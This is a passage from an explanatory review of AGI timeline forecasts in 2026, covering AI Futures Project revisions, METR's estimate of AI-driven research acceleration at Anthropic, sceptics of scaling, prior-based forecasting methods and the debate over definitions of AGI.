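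Newspapers made the delay look larger by confusing the mode with the median. Scenarios also tend to place events too early. If the writers repeatedly ask what will most likely happen next, as one reader understood Kokotajlo to have done, they give each step its most likely length. But a step can take far longer than that and not much less, so its average length is greater. If each of five steps will most likely take three months but takes five on average, the scenario will last 15 months, while the average time for all five steps is 25 months.

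Evidence played a larger part in April 2026. According to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, METR had revised its measurements and new models had continued the faster trend seen since 2024, so Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. In the simple calculation above, that makes AC arrive 18 months earlier. Reducing the required time horizon from three years to one, which reflected a change of opinion about what AC requires, makes it arrive another six months earlier.

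The August dates came from the new methods. All three forecasters thought AC had a 10 per cent chance of arriving by about the middle of 2027, but their dates for a 90 per cent chance were much further apart. Kokotajlo's was April 2030, Brendan Halstead's was 2050 and Lifland's was 2070. Halstead's median was January 2029.

In August, the group also changed what its dates mean. Its documentation had implied that the forecasts allowed for government intervention and other slowdowns, but some members had been assuming the opposite. The group decided to forecast when AI would reach each milestone if companies went as fast as is technically feasible. It describes its dates as slightly earlier overall, but nobody can tell how much of the movement between April and August comes from this change.

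The condition became more important in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the leading companies to slow down together, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the idea. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 60 per cent chance by the end of 2027 if nobody slows down, and thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a slowdown that would delay it beyond then. The overall chance is 42 per cent, so they expect SAR by the end of 2027 under the group's condition but not without it.

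In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all predicted that SAR would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no major deliberate slowdown. They put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at between 35 and 65 per cent. Kokotajlo's August date of November 2027 was for AC, so it is not directly comparable with his November date of 2027 for SAR. For the same milestone, his median moved about one year earlier and Lifland's about three years earlier.

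### METR's estimate of the pace at Anthropic

The main reason for the November revision was a report METR had published five days earlier, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing use and staff surveys, and they interviewed about 15 people.

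They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The most concrete evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI in research.

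Lifland and colleagues translated this into AI making progress 1.7 times as fast. The arithmetic is roughly that 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. Speeding up overall progress by this much takes far more than making staff 1.7 times as productive. If half of normal progress comes from adding computing power, for example, and AI speeds up only the other half, that half has to go 2.4 times as fast to raise the total to 1.7. Researchers' own work must speed up even more, because they also have to wait for experiments.

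Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive, the group's simulation had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such an effect by November 2026. The estimate also put Anthropic five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, whereas in August the group had judged that events were moving at 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace, with uplift furthest behind. In December 2025 the group had pushed back its forecast dates, largely because it expected partial automation to speed up research less than it had previously thought. If METR is right, that revision went in the wrong direction.

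Lifland and colleagues estimated the date of SAR in several ways:

| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's estimates of their own uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each index point on uplift | July or December 2027 |
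| Use a simple model of self-improving software by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the simulation runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The last method keeps only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In the typical run it keeps, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which Halstead cites, suggest that this is possible. In those results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, though only on tasks with checkable answers. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates became later, because the speed-up then grew more slowly between May and November than in most runs.

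Most of these six methods depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's data, so they aren't independent evidence. If those sources exaggerate the speed-up, most of the dates are too early.

### How far to trust the estimate

Few people can check METR's estimate, because Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential from the report and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, who said that the details were commercially sensitive and would have shown competitors how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

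In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), a sceptic of an intelligence explosion complains that the report leaves out too much. Cotra, who now works at METR, says the debate urgently needs more and better evidence. The magazine also reports that METR depends on the company's cooperation for access.

METR itself pointed out weaknesses in the evidence that remains public. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's warning that the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. It also reports METR's warning that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make current progress look fast by comparison. Redwood Research's finding that AI is far better at easily checked tasks makes the first warning more serious. METR called the staff's 12-fold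 estimate very weak evidence because it came from a quick poll and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company equally.

The evidence for acceleration also depends on a few recent data points. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the report, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models can still argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. The evidence against this comes from unreleased models, three of which Anthropic finished training between July and October 2026.

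A forecaster who had trusted the simulation could reasonably have revised their forecast less than the AI Futures Project did. Such a forecaster might give a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up this large, and expect METR to report one 90 per cent of the time if it was real. If METR would also report one 10 per cent of the time when it was not real, a report would raise the chance that it is real to only 27 per cent. If METR would make that mistake 2 per cent of the time, the chance would rise to 65 per cent. The size of the revision therefore depends on how much the forecaster trusts METR's judgement about evidence that the public can't see, and on how much they trusted the original 4 per cent. The group had good reason not to trust that figure much, because it had already moved its dates by years when it rebuilt the simulation.

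Even if the estimate were accurate, current AI would still fall short of SAR. Staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly as an assistant. According to McCandlish, METR also concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the investigation.

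Evidence from other companies suggests slower progress. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than METR's chart or *AI 2027* would imply. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completed with 80 per cent success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either would predict. Naam used hardly any data from Anthropic, which had not published comparable figures, so Anthropic may be moving faster. At all three companies, AI's benchmark results may also be improving faster than its performance on real work.

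Mowshowitz accepts most of METR's findings but gives lower odds than the AI Futures Project. *Quickly, There's No Time* puts the chance of SAR in 2027 a little below 50 per cent. One reason is that when progress speeds up further progress, a small error in the estimated rate of acceleration causes a large error in the predicted date. Mowshowitz also thinks that people who sharply revised their forecasts in November should have done so months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already been describing the same acceleration. Mowshowitz would be surprised, but not shocked, if nobody had built anything close to a SAR by the end of 2028, assuming no slowdown.

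## Forecasts that assume today's methods are not enough

The AI Futures Project extends trends in what language models can do to forecast when AI research will be automated. This works if larger models and more of the same training are enough to reach the target. If the target needs a learning method that nobody has invented, trends in computing power can be used to estimate when companies could afford to use it, but not when someone will invent it. Sarma and colleagues list this among the limits of extrapolation, which cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus.

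They also find that people who think scaling will be enough mostly expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Those who think something new is needed give dates from the 2030s to the 2050s or later. This second group has to forecast when the discovery will happen and how long it will then take to build the AI in question.

### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research in March 2025. A panel of 24 researchers wrote it and surveyed the society's wider community, receiving 475 responses. The chapter on AGI reports that 76 per cent of respondents rated "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI as "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. The question covered every current approach, though commentators often shorten the result to a belief that language models won't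 become AGI.

Two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in universities, 19 per cent worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students. Companies that train the largest models therefore had little weight. Respondents also chose which of the 17 topics to answer. Just over 55 per cent answered the questions on reasoning, and 36 per cent answered those for another chapter, AAAI's *AI Perception vs. Reality* (2025). If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the 76 per cent is a share of somewhere between 170 and 260 people.

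We can infer very little about dates from the result, because the question didn't include any. A researcher who expected the missing method in 2028 and one who expected it in 2080 could both have answered "very unlikely". The word "unlikely" can also mean a one-in-five chance, which is high enough to matter to a planner.

It is also unclear how large a change respondents thought was necessary. The panel worked between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025, as companies began training models to reason at length before answering. Someone who doubted scaling in 2023 might count that training as the new method they thought was missing, or as more of the same. If AGI needs two more changes of that size, scaling alone will not produce it, but it could still arrive within a few years.

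### Abilities that language models may lack

According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* (2025), the AAAI panel named several gaps in current AI, including long-term planning, learning continuously and remembering particular events as people do. Other critics name similar gaps but disagree about the cause.

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, thinks the problem is the architecture of language models, which learn to predict the next piece of text. He argues that a system built this way lacks a world model, an internal picture of how things work that would let it plan and predict the results of its actions. His alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, compresses what it observes into an abstract summary and predicts the next summary, so it can ignore details that don't matter. *Scaling works. These researchers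 are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026), an article in Transformer, an online publication about AI, describes a robot that used a version of this design to move objects it had never seen before.

The evidence that language models lack world models is mixed. Transformer reports that when researchers trained a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it the board or the rules, its internal activity came to represent the board. Another group trained models to give almost perfect driving directions in New York, but found that the models' internal maps contained impossible streets.

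LeCun's date is less sceptical than his reputation suggests. In 2024 he said that human-level AI "will take several years if not a decade", though it could take much longer. His approach may itself need a lot of scaling. Oliver Cameron, whose company builds world models, compared them in 2026 with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, which came four years before GPT-4.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error), thinks today's methods fall short because of how developers train language models. Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods using a lot of computation beat attempts to build in human knowledge, and people often cite it in support of scaling. But language models learn mostly from what people have written, and they stop learning when training ends. Sutton wants systems that keep learning from the results of their own actions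 for as long as they run. His former student David Silver raised over $1 billion in 2026 for a company that aims to build such systems without imitating human data. In the 2010s Sutton estimated a 25 per cent chance that we would understand intelligence well enough to build minds like ours by 2030, and a 50 per cent chance by 2040.

In a 2019 paper, François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, which depends on how much experience it needs. A high score at a task is therefore weak evidence of intelligence, since a developer can achieve one with enough training data. For example, a learner in Florida has to log 50 supervised hours before getting a driving licence, while Waymo's driving system has covered more than 200 million miles. In 2025, after models had begun to adapt to some unfamiliar puzzles, Chollet shortened his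 estimate for AGI from ten years to about five.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel based his version of the argument on over 100 hours spent trying to get language models to tidy transcripts and pick out clips (Patel 2025). The models did these tasks fairly well but never got better at them, whereas his human editors improved by noticing what worked. A model can pick up a user's preferences within a session, but it loses them when the session ends. Patel compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and handing written notes to the next. He estimated that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared.

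Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI would be able to do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing people for missing invoices. Patel also gave even odds that by 2032 AI would be able to learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does. Patel expected this second kind of AI to become superintelligent quickly even without better algorithms, because its copies would pool what they learned in different jobs.

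Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, names much the same gaps as Patel and the AAAI panel. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) summarises an April 2026 interview in which he listed continual learning, memory, reasoning and consistency. He also sees a roughly 50 per cent chance that one or two big ideas are still missing, yet he expects AGI in 2028 or 2029.

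| Forecaster | What is missing | AI that the date refers to | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2024 | A world model to plan with | Human-level AI | Several years to a decade, perhaps much longer |
| Sutton, 2010s | Learning from its own experience | Minds that rival people's | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2040 |
| Chollet, 2025 | Learning new skills efficiently | AGI that learns as efficiently as people | About 2030 |
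| Patel, June 2025 | Learning on the job | AI that learns any white-collar job as people do | Even odds by 2032 |
| Hassabis, 2026 | Continual learning, memory, reasoning, consistency | AGI | 2028 or 2029 |

Most of these dates are earlier than 2047, the date for HLMI in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. People who doubt that today's methods are enough can still expect AGI soon if they think the gap is small or that many capable people are working to close it.

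### A learning algorithm like the brain's

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI modelled on the brain, thinks the gap is large and that developers could close it suddenly. In Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), AGI means AI that could, for example, write a business plan, found a company and build it up to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. Superintelligence means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field. Byrnes believes language models will never do either, however they are trained, but does not argue for this in the post.

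Byrnes argues that a better method exists. He thinks that the cortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, runs more or less the same learning algorithm throughout. The algorithm has to be simple enough for the human genome to encode it. It must also be very general, because the same brain that evolved on the African savannah also invented farming, science and rockets. Neuroscientists have dozens of competing theories of how the algorithm works, and none yields a program that can do what the cortex does.

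Byrnes guesses that training such an AI to human level would take roughly 2 × 10²² operations, about a thousandth of the computing used to train GPT-4. That is a fifteenth of what GPT-3 needed and a fiftieth of Cotra's estimate of what one brain computes by age 32. If Byrnes is right, developers have had enough computing power for years and lack only the idea, so trends in chips or budgets would not help predict when such an AI will arrive.

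An AI that learns like the brain would also arrive with little warning. Language models became useful early because they could copy what people had already written. A brain-like AI would have to learn from scratch, as the chess program AlphaZero did, and it would attract little attention until it could do things that language models couldn't. By then its developers would have solved most of the hard problems. Byrnes expects only 0 to 30 person-years of further work between the first impressive result and superintelligence, taking two years at most. By his estimate, the same stretch takes millions of person-years in the *AI 2027* scenario.

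One reader disputes the speed. The reader argues that developers would have a crude version of the algorithm before a good one, and could run it on a huge cluster or combine it with a language model. Somebody would then automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer. The reader adds that a simple idea can take a long time to develop. Modern language models took many years of research, though the reader thinks a 30-page guide could convey their core.

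One of Byrnes's readers estimates that a program like AlphaZero needs 30 to 300 times as much computing to go from playing Go like a skilled human to playing far better than the best human. At the rate effective compute has been growing, that increase would take one and a half to two and a half years. But if the AI starts on a single gaming computer, as Byrnes expects, a company could buy 300 times as much computing that week. So the disagreement about speed depends largely on how much computing the first working version needs. If that version is a thousand times less efficient than Byrnes estimates, it would need about as much computing as GPT-4 did, which a large company could still provide.

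Byrnes estimates that the arrival date is "probably 5 to 25 years" away, or about 2030 to 2050, but says that nobody knows. He considers 2030 possible because the first large language models appeared only five years before GPT-4, and 2050 possible because a simple answer can go undiscovered for a long time.

Other readers of *Foom & Doom 1* thought the range was too early. One saw no reason to expect a better method within five or ten years if language models fail, since neuroscientists have long been looking for the brain's algorithm. Another replied that researchers can now afford to experiment at the right scale. This reader estimated that a training run using as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime cost about $200,000 in 2025 and would cost $30,000 five years later, and thought such reasons could justify up to about a 25 per cent chance within ten years.

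### Finding the missing method with today's AI

Some forecasters accept that language models lack something important but still expect AGI soon, partly because the gap may be a matter of degree. In a reply to Patel, Ryan Greenblatt suggests that people learn on the job mainly by noticing when something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles reinforcement learning. AI is worse than people at judging its own work and at learning from few examples, but it is improving at both. Inefficient learning also matters less to a company that can train one model on far more experience than any employee gets and then run many copies of it. Even so, Greenblatt and Patel had roughly the same median date for AI causing drastic change, 2032.

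Another reason is that AI may speed up the search. Daniel Kokotajlo agreed with Patel that AI would do a small business's taxes by about 2028, but where Patel gave even odds of human-like learning by 2032, Kokotajlo gave even odds by the end of 2028. He expects AI to have taken over much of AI research by then, so that ideas that would otherwise have come in 2032 will come within the same year. Their forecasts for AI that learns on the job thus differ by four years, although they nearly agree about what AI will be able to do just beforehand. *Beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026), a personal forecast posted on a forum, makes the same argument. It predicts that transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models, will not become transformative AI but will help people find something that does, and that this will take 2 to 10 years.

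This argument fails if research requires the missing ability. Researchers build up judgement over months of experiments, which is the kind of learning Patel thinks language models can't do. Byrnes expects language models to remain useful tools, comparable to a programming library, and to contribute little to finding a new type of AI.

Patel (2025) noted in December that AI companies were paying for training environments that teach models specific skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel argued that this money is wasted if AI will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if it won't. The companies could reasonably reply that they don't know when continual learning will arrive, and that a model that can use Excel earns money in the meantime.

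### The evidence of 2026

AI's progress in mathematics has counted against the sceptics of today's methods. Byrnes wrote in June 2025 that language models that learn by imitating people have a natural ceiling at what people already know. A reader asked whether training on problems that a computer can check would remove that limit, because a proof checker can reward a correct proof that no person has ever found. In the same discussion, someone who works a lot with mathematics complained that OpenAI's o3 model got difficult proofs wrong at least 95 per cent of the time. Fifteen months later, OpenAI's models solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

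Byrnes used the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, to show that a problem can stay open for decades and still have an elegant solution. Researchers later proved it with AI, in November 2026. The proof fits his claim that a long search can end suddenly, but it fits less well with his expectation that AI would be only a minor tool in finding new ideas.

The results also bear on a third camp, which wants to combine neural networks with symbolic AI, programs that apply explicit logical rules. About 62 per cent of those who answered AAAI's questions on reasoning thought symbolic techniques would have to supply at least half of what AI needs to reason like a person. Yuan Cao, the founder of a company in this camp, told Transformer that language models can't produce truly new ideas on their own because they only recombine what they have stored. If he is right, recombination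 was enough to solve a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve. Cao's camp can reply that the software that checked the proof was symbolic.

Proofs are unusually easy to check, though, so success in mathematics may not carry over to other work. In 2026 Byrnes compared language models to chess engines, which improve every year but will never be good at anything except chess. He expects language models to keep improving at some things and to stay bad at others that matter more. AI's time horizon has grown faster than most forecasters expected, but this is consistent with his view because the time horizon is measured on software tasks that a computer can score.

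There are few good measurements of messier work, such as running a café for a year, which comes closer than any proof to what Byrnes and Patel say is missing. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026* (2026), a review of the year's evidence, describes some odd attempts, including simulated vending machine businesses, a group of AI agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It lists the gap between tidy and messy work among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

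For research, the main evidence is METR's estimate of how much AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic. If METR is right, AI has already sped up the kind of work that might produce a new method, but the estimate covers progress on well-specified tasks. Someone looking for a new learning algorithm has no rising score to show they are getting closer until the algorithm starts to beat language models. AI might therefore double the speed of ordinary improvements but help much less with finding a new algorithm.

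Some forecasters still changed their minds because of the estimate. Mowshowitz lists Patel among those who in November 2026 moved to earlier dates, so Patel's June 2025 forecast of 2032 is out of date. The AI Futures Project now expects SAR in 2027. If that happens and progress then stalls because AI still can't learn on the job, the sceptics will have been right about the architecture. Kokotajlo will have been right about the date if the automated researchers solve that problem within months.

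### Forecasting without an architecture

A forecaster can also avoid choosing between these views by basing the forecast on how long people have been trying. Open Philanthropy did this in Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), whose forecast Karnofsky used as a starting point. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much effort people put in each year and that they have not yet built AGI. He defines AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The definition doesn't restrict how the programs work.

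As Epoch AI's *Grokking Semi-informative priors* explains, the simplest version treats each year as a trial with a constant but unknown chance of success. The forecaster chooses a chance for the first year and lowers it after each failure. Suppose the first chance is 1 in 300, which implies even odds of success within about 300 years. With Davidson's preferred settings, each failure adds one to the second number. After 64 failed years, the chance for the next year is 1 in 364, then 1 in 365, and so on. The chance of failing in all of the next 16 years, up to the end of 2036, is

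(299 + 64) ÷ (299 + 64 + 16) = 363 ÷ 379 ≈ 96 per cent

which leaves about 4 per cent for AGI.

Sixty-four years without AGI lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, so the chance assumed for the first year matters much more. An older formula, Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, starts at 1 in 2 and gives a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2036. Davidson rejected it because nobody in 1956 should have thought AGI had an even chance of arriving within a year. He compared AGI with other ambitious technologies that scientists were explicitly trying to build, and with inventions that transformed work and society. Based on these comparisons, he chose a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100.

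The definition of a trial also matters. Instead of years, a forecaster can count percentage increases in the total work that AI researchers have done, or in the computing power used to train the largest systems. The table gives Davidson's probabilities of AGI by the end of 2036.

| What counts as a trial | Low first chance | Central | High | High, counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
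| An increase in researchers' total work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| An increase in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

The lower rows give higher numbers because both quantities were growing fast. Davidson assumed that the number of AI researchers would grow by 11 per cent a year, compared with 4 per cent for American research in general. If each 1 per cent increase counts as a trial and total work grows at the same rate as the number of researchers, 16 years contain about 168 trials at 11 per cent and 63 at 4 per cent. Faster growth therefore fits more trials into the same period, and success may come sooner. Half the weight in the central figure for computing power is also on a later starting point, when the computing needed to run a human brain first became affordable.

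Davidson's overall estimate gave equal weight to the three kinds of trial and reserved 10 per cent for the possibility that AGI can't be built. He chose these weights by intuition. The result was an 8 per cent chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20 per cent chance by 2100. Other inputs he found plausible gave 1 to 18 per cent by 2036.

The method ignores almost everything that has happened in AI. If nobody has built AGI by the end of 2026, the calendar-year version gives about 2.6 per cent for the ten years to 2036, down from the 4 per cent it gave for the 16 years to 2036, even though AI went from GPT-3 to solving a Millennium problem in the meantime. The version based on computing power would respond better, because spending has risen faster than Davidson assumed. He assumed that spending on computing for the largest system would reach $1 billion by 2036, 11 years later than Cotra did.

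Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the missing method alone. It uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it has lasted so far. Transformers were nine years old in 2026, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine years. The chance that it comes within t years is t ÷ (t + 9), which reaches 25 per cent after three years. For an advance as important as modern deep learning, which was 16 years old, the median wait is 16 years and the chance reaches 25 per cent after about five. So even someone who is sure that AGI needs a new method should see a substantial chance of finding one by about 2030.

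This has nearly the same form as the Laplace formula that Davidson rejected, but it is easier to defend here because AI researchers have made several big advances, whereas nobody had ever built AGI. But the next advance may not supply the missing ability. The answer also depends on which advance one counts from. If one counts from the long reasoning of 2024, only two years ago, the median wait would be two years.

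The post also argues that extrapolating from language models may work even if they never become AGI. Companies will keep using them as long as scaling works, then try alternatives that researchers have already proposed, with enormous computing power ready to use. It took five years to get from the first transformer to ChatGPT, but companies spent most of that time scaling up. This argument assumes that a suitable alternative will already exist when scaling stops working. If the missing method is an algorithm of the brain that neuroscientists haven't worked out, progress could stall for decades.

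Forecasters who are unsure which view is right can combine them. Suppose someone at the end of 2026 gives today's methods a 25 per cent chance of being enough, and in that case expects AGI by 2032 with 80 per cent probability. Otherwise AGI needs an advance as important as the transformer, which has a 40 per cent chance of arriving within six years under Lindy's law. If AGI follows at once, the overall probability by 2032 is

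0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 50 per cent.

If only half of such advances were the right one, the probability would fall to 35 per cent. This person would have answered "unlikely" in AAAI's survey.

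## The 2026 dispute over whether AGI has arrived

In 2026, some technology executives said AGI had already arrived, while forecasters were arguing over how many years away it was. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said so in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*, and again in September. On 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, presented the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, to reporters. He told them, "For me personally, I do think we're there," and ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* reports that he expected people to look back and date AGI to "about this time".

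Two weeks later, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg called such announcements premature, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. In October the company's head, Demis Hassabis, put AGI two to three years away. All of these people could see roughly what Astra and its rivals could do. They disagreed mainly about what an AI must be able to do to count as AGI.

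### What the executives meant by AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* splits this into two requirements, that the system handle many kinds of work and that it do so without a person directing every step. Astra has made more progress on the second requirement. It operates ordinary software through the screen, as a person does, and in a demonstration video it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while trying to book a tennis court.

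There is less evidence that GPT-6 Astra outperforms people at most work. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scores 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks, and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which tests whole workflows. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 18.1 per cent on AutomationBench. The announcement gives no human scores for either test. OpenAI's GDPval, which compares AI with professionals, would have been more relevant, but TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the 'AGI Era' Has Arrived* points out that the launch materials left it out.

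Brockman, quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" rather than arguing from the charter. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but "it hasn't played out like that at all". He thinks what matters is whether a system can learn from its users and adapt to their needs, and that it is a detail whether it does this by changing its neural network or by writing notes to itself and reading them later. Dwarkesh Patel, whose forecast was for AI that learns on the job, thought such notes were a poor substitute for learning.

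Hassabis sets a much higher standard. At Davos in January 2026, in remarks quoted in Marcus's *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, he said that AGI must "exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can". He included inventing a theory as original as general relativity, creating a new genre of art, and physical skills like those of athletes. He did not consider proving a conjecture enough, because coming up with an important one is much harder. By this standard, AI's solutions to famous mathematical problems in 2026 are only modest progress towards AGI.

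The Free Press Journal, summarising an October magazine profile, describes what Hassabis calls the Einstein Test, in which developers would train an AI only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could work out general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The test is more definite than "all cognitive capabilities" because physicists could easily recognise the right answer. However, hardly any human could pass it, and it would be hard to run fairly. The developers know the answer and might unintentionally steer the training towards it. An AI might also fail for lack of data, since there is far less text from before 1911 than today's models train on.

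In December 2025 and January 2026, Hassabis expected AGI in five to ten years. By late spring his estimate was 2030, give or take a year, and by October it was 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide attributes part of the change to progress with AI agents, and reports that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology more seriously. His definition of AGI may also have changed, since the October account of it covers only cognitive abilities, whereas in January he had included physical ones.

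Legg gives separate forecasts for two kinds of AGI. In The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he defines minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI could do everything human minds can do, including creating new scientific theories and symphonies. He gives minimal AGI a 50 per cent chance by 2028 and expects full AGI three to six years later.

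| Forecaster | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman | AGI, by personal judgement | About September 2026 |
| Legg | Minimal AGI: the cognitive tasks most people typically do | 50% by 2028 |
| Legg | Full AGI: everything human minds can do | Three to six years after minimal AGI |
| Hassabis | AGI: everything human minds can do | 2028 or 2029 |

Legg and Hassabis both mention 2028, but their forecasts differ. Hassabis's definition of AGI is close to Legg's full AGI. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, Legg's estimate puts full AGI between 2031 and 2034, at least two years later than Hassabis expects it.

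Legg also proposed a two-stage test for minimal AGI. An AI would first have to pass tests of all the typical cognitive tasks. Teams with full access to the system would then spend months looking for something ordinary that it can't do, and it would qualify if they found nothing. Developers could not train for the second stage as they can for a published checklist like those on Metaculus, because the testers choose their questions after the system exists. However, the result would depend on how hard the testers look. One odd weakness, such as misreading a certain kind of picture, could delay the verdict for years after the AI could do most office jobs.

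### Why the definitions have come apart

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher who once sat on OpenAI's board, calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. When the term spread in the early 2000s, people used it to distinguish a hoped-for general AI from programs that could only filter spam or recognise postcodes. No definition was close to being met, so the differences between them hardly mattered. Toner thinks the term stopped being useful around 2022, because ChatGPT was clearly general in some sense but clearly below human level in most ways. By early 2026, serious people had announced AGI on at least three occasions, while others still thought it was a decade or more away.

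If AI had improved evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a person, a single system would have met nearly all the definitions of AGI at about the same time. Suppose instead that AI acquires ten abilities one after another, at equal intervals, and that one definition requires six of them and another requires all ten. If the first and last abilities arrive a year apart, the two definitions give dates about five months apart. If they arrive 20 years apart, the dates are about nine years apart. The choice of definition therefore matters far more when the abilities arrive further apart.

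Toner therefore suggests that people who expect AGI to change everything should name the milestone they think will cause the change. She gives four examples.

| Milestone | Change that might follow | Difficulty for a forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | An intelligence explosion | Outsiders can't see how much work an AI company's staff still do |
| AI as adaptable as people | Massive, permanent job losses | The results of adaptability tests depend on how people run them |
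| AI that needs no humans for energy, chips or anything else | AI could dispense with people | It takes robots, mines and factories as well as capable AI |
| AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration | A radical change in how people treat AI | Nobody agrees on a test |

Automated research is the easiest of these to forecast. The AI Futures Project publishes forecast dates for a version of it, and METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up work at Anthropic measures progress towards it. Adaptability is harder to forecast, but Patel's forecast shows that it can be done.

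Self-sufficient AI is easy to describe, but its arrival is very hard to forecast. Every step from mining to chip manufacture would have to run without people, so the date depends on the last step to be automated, much as it depends on the last occupation in the LEAP panel's definition of AGI. Forecasters have no trend to extend, and nobody would dismiss the whole workforce just to test whether AI could manage without it. For consciousness, a forecaster could only predict when most experts, or some government, will say that an AI is conscious, and that judgment may be wrong.

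Naming a milestone makes disagreements easier to find, though it doesn't always make forecasting easier. Two people who give different dates for automated research at least know that they disagree about AI research.

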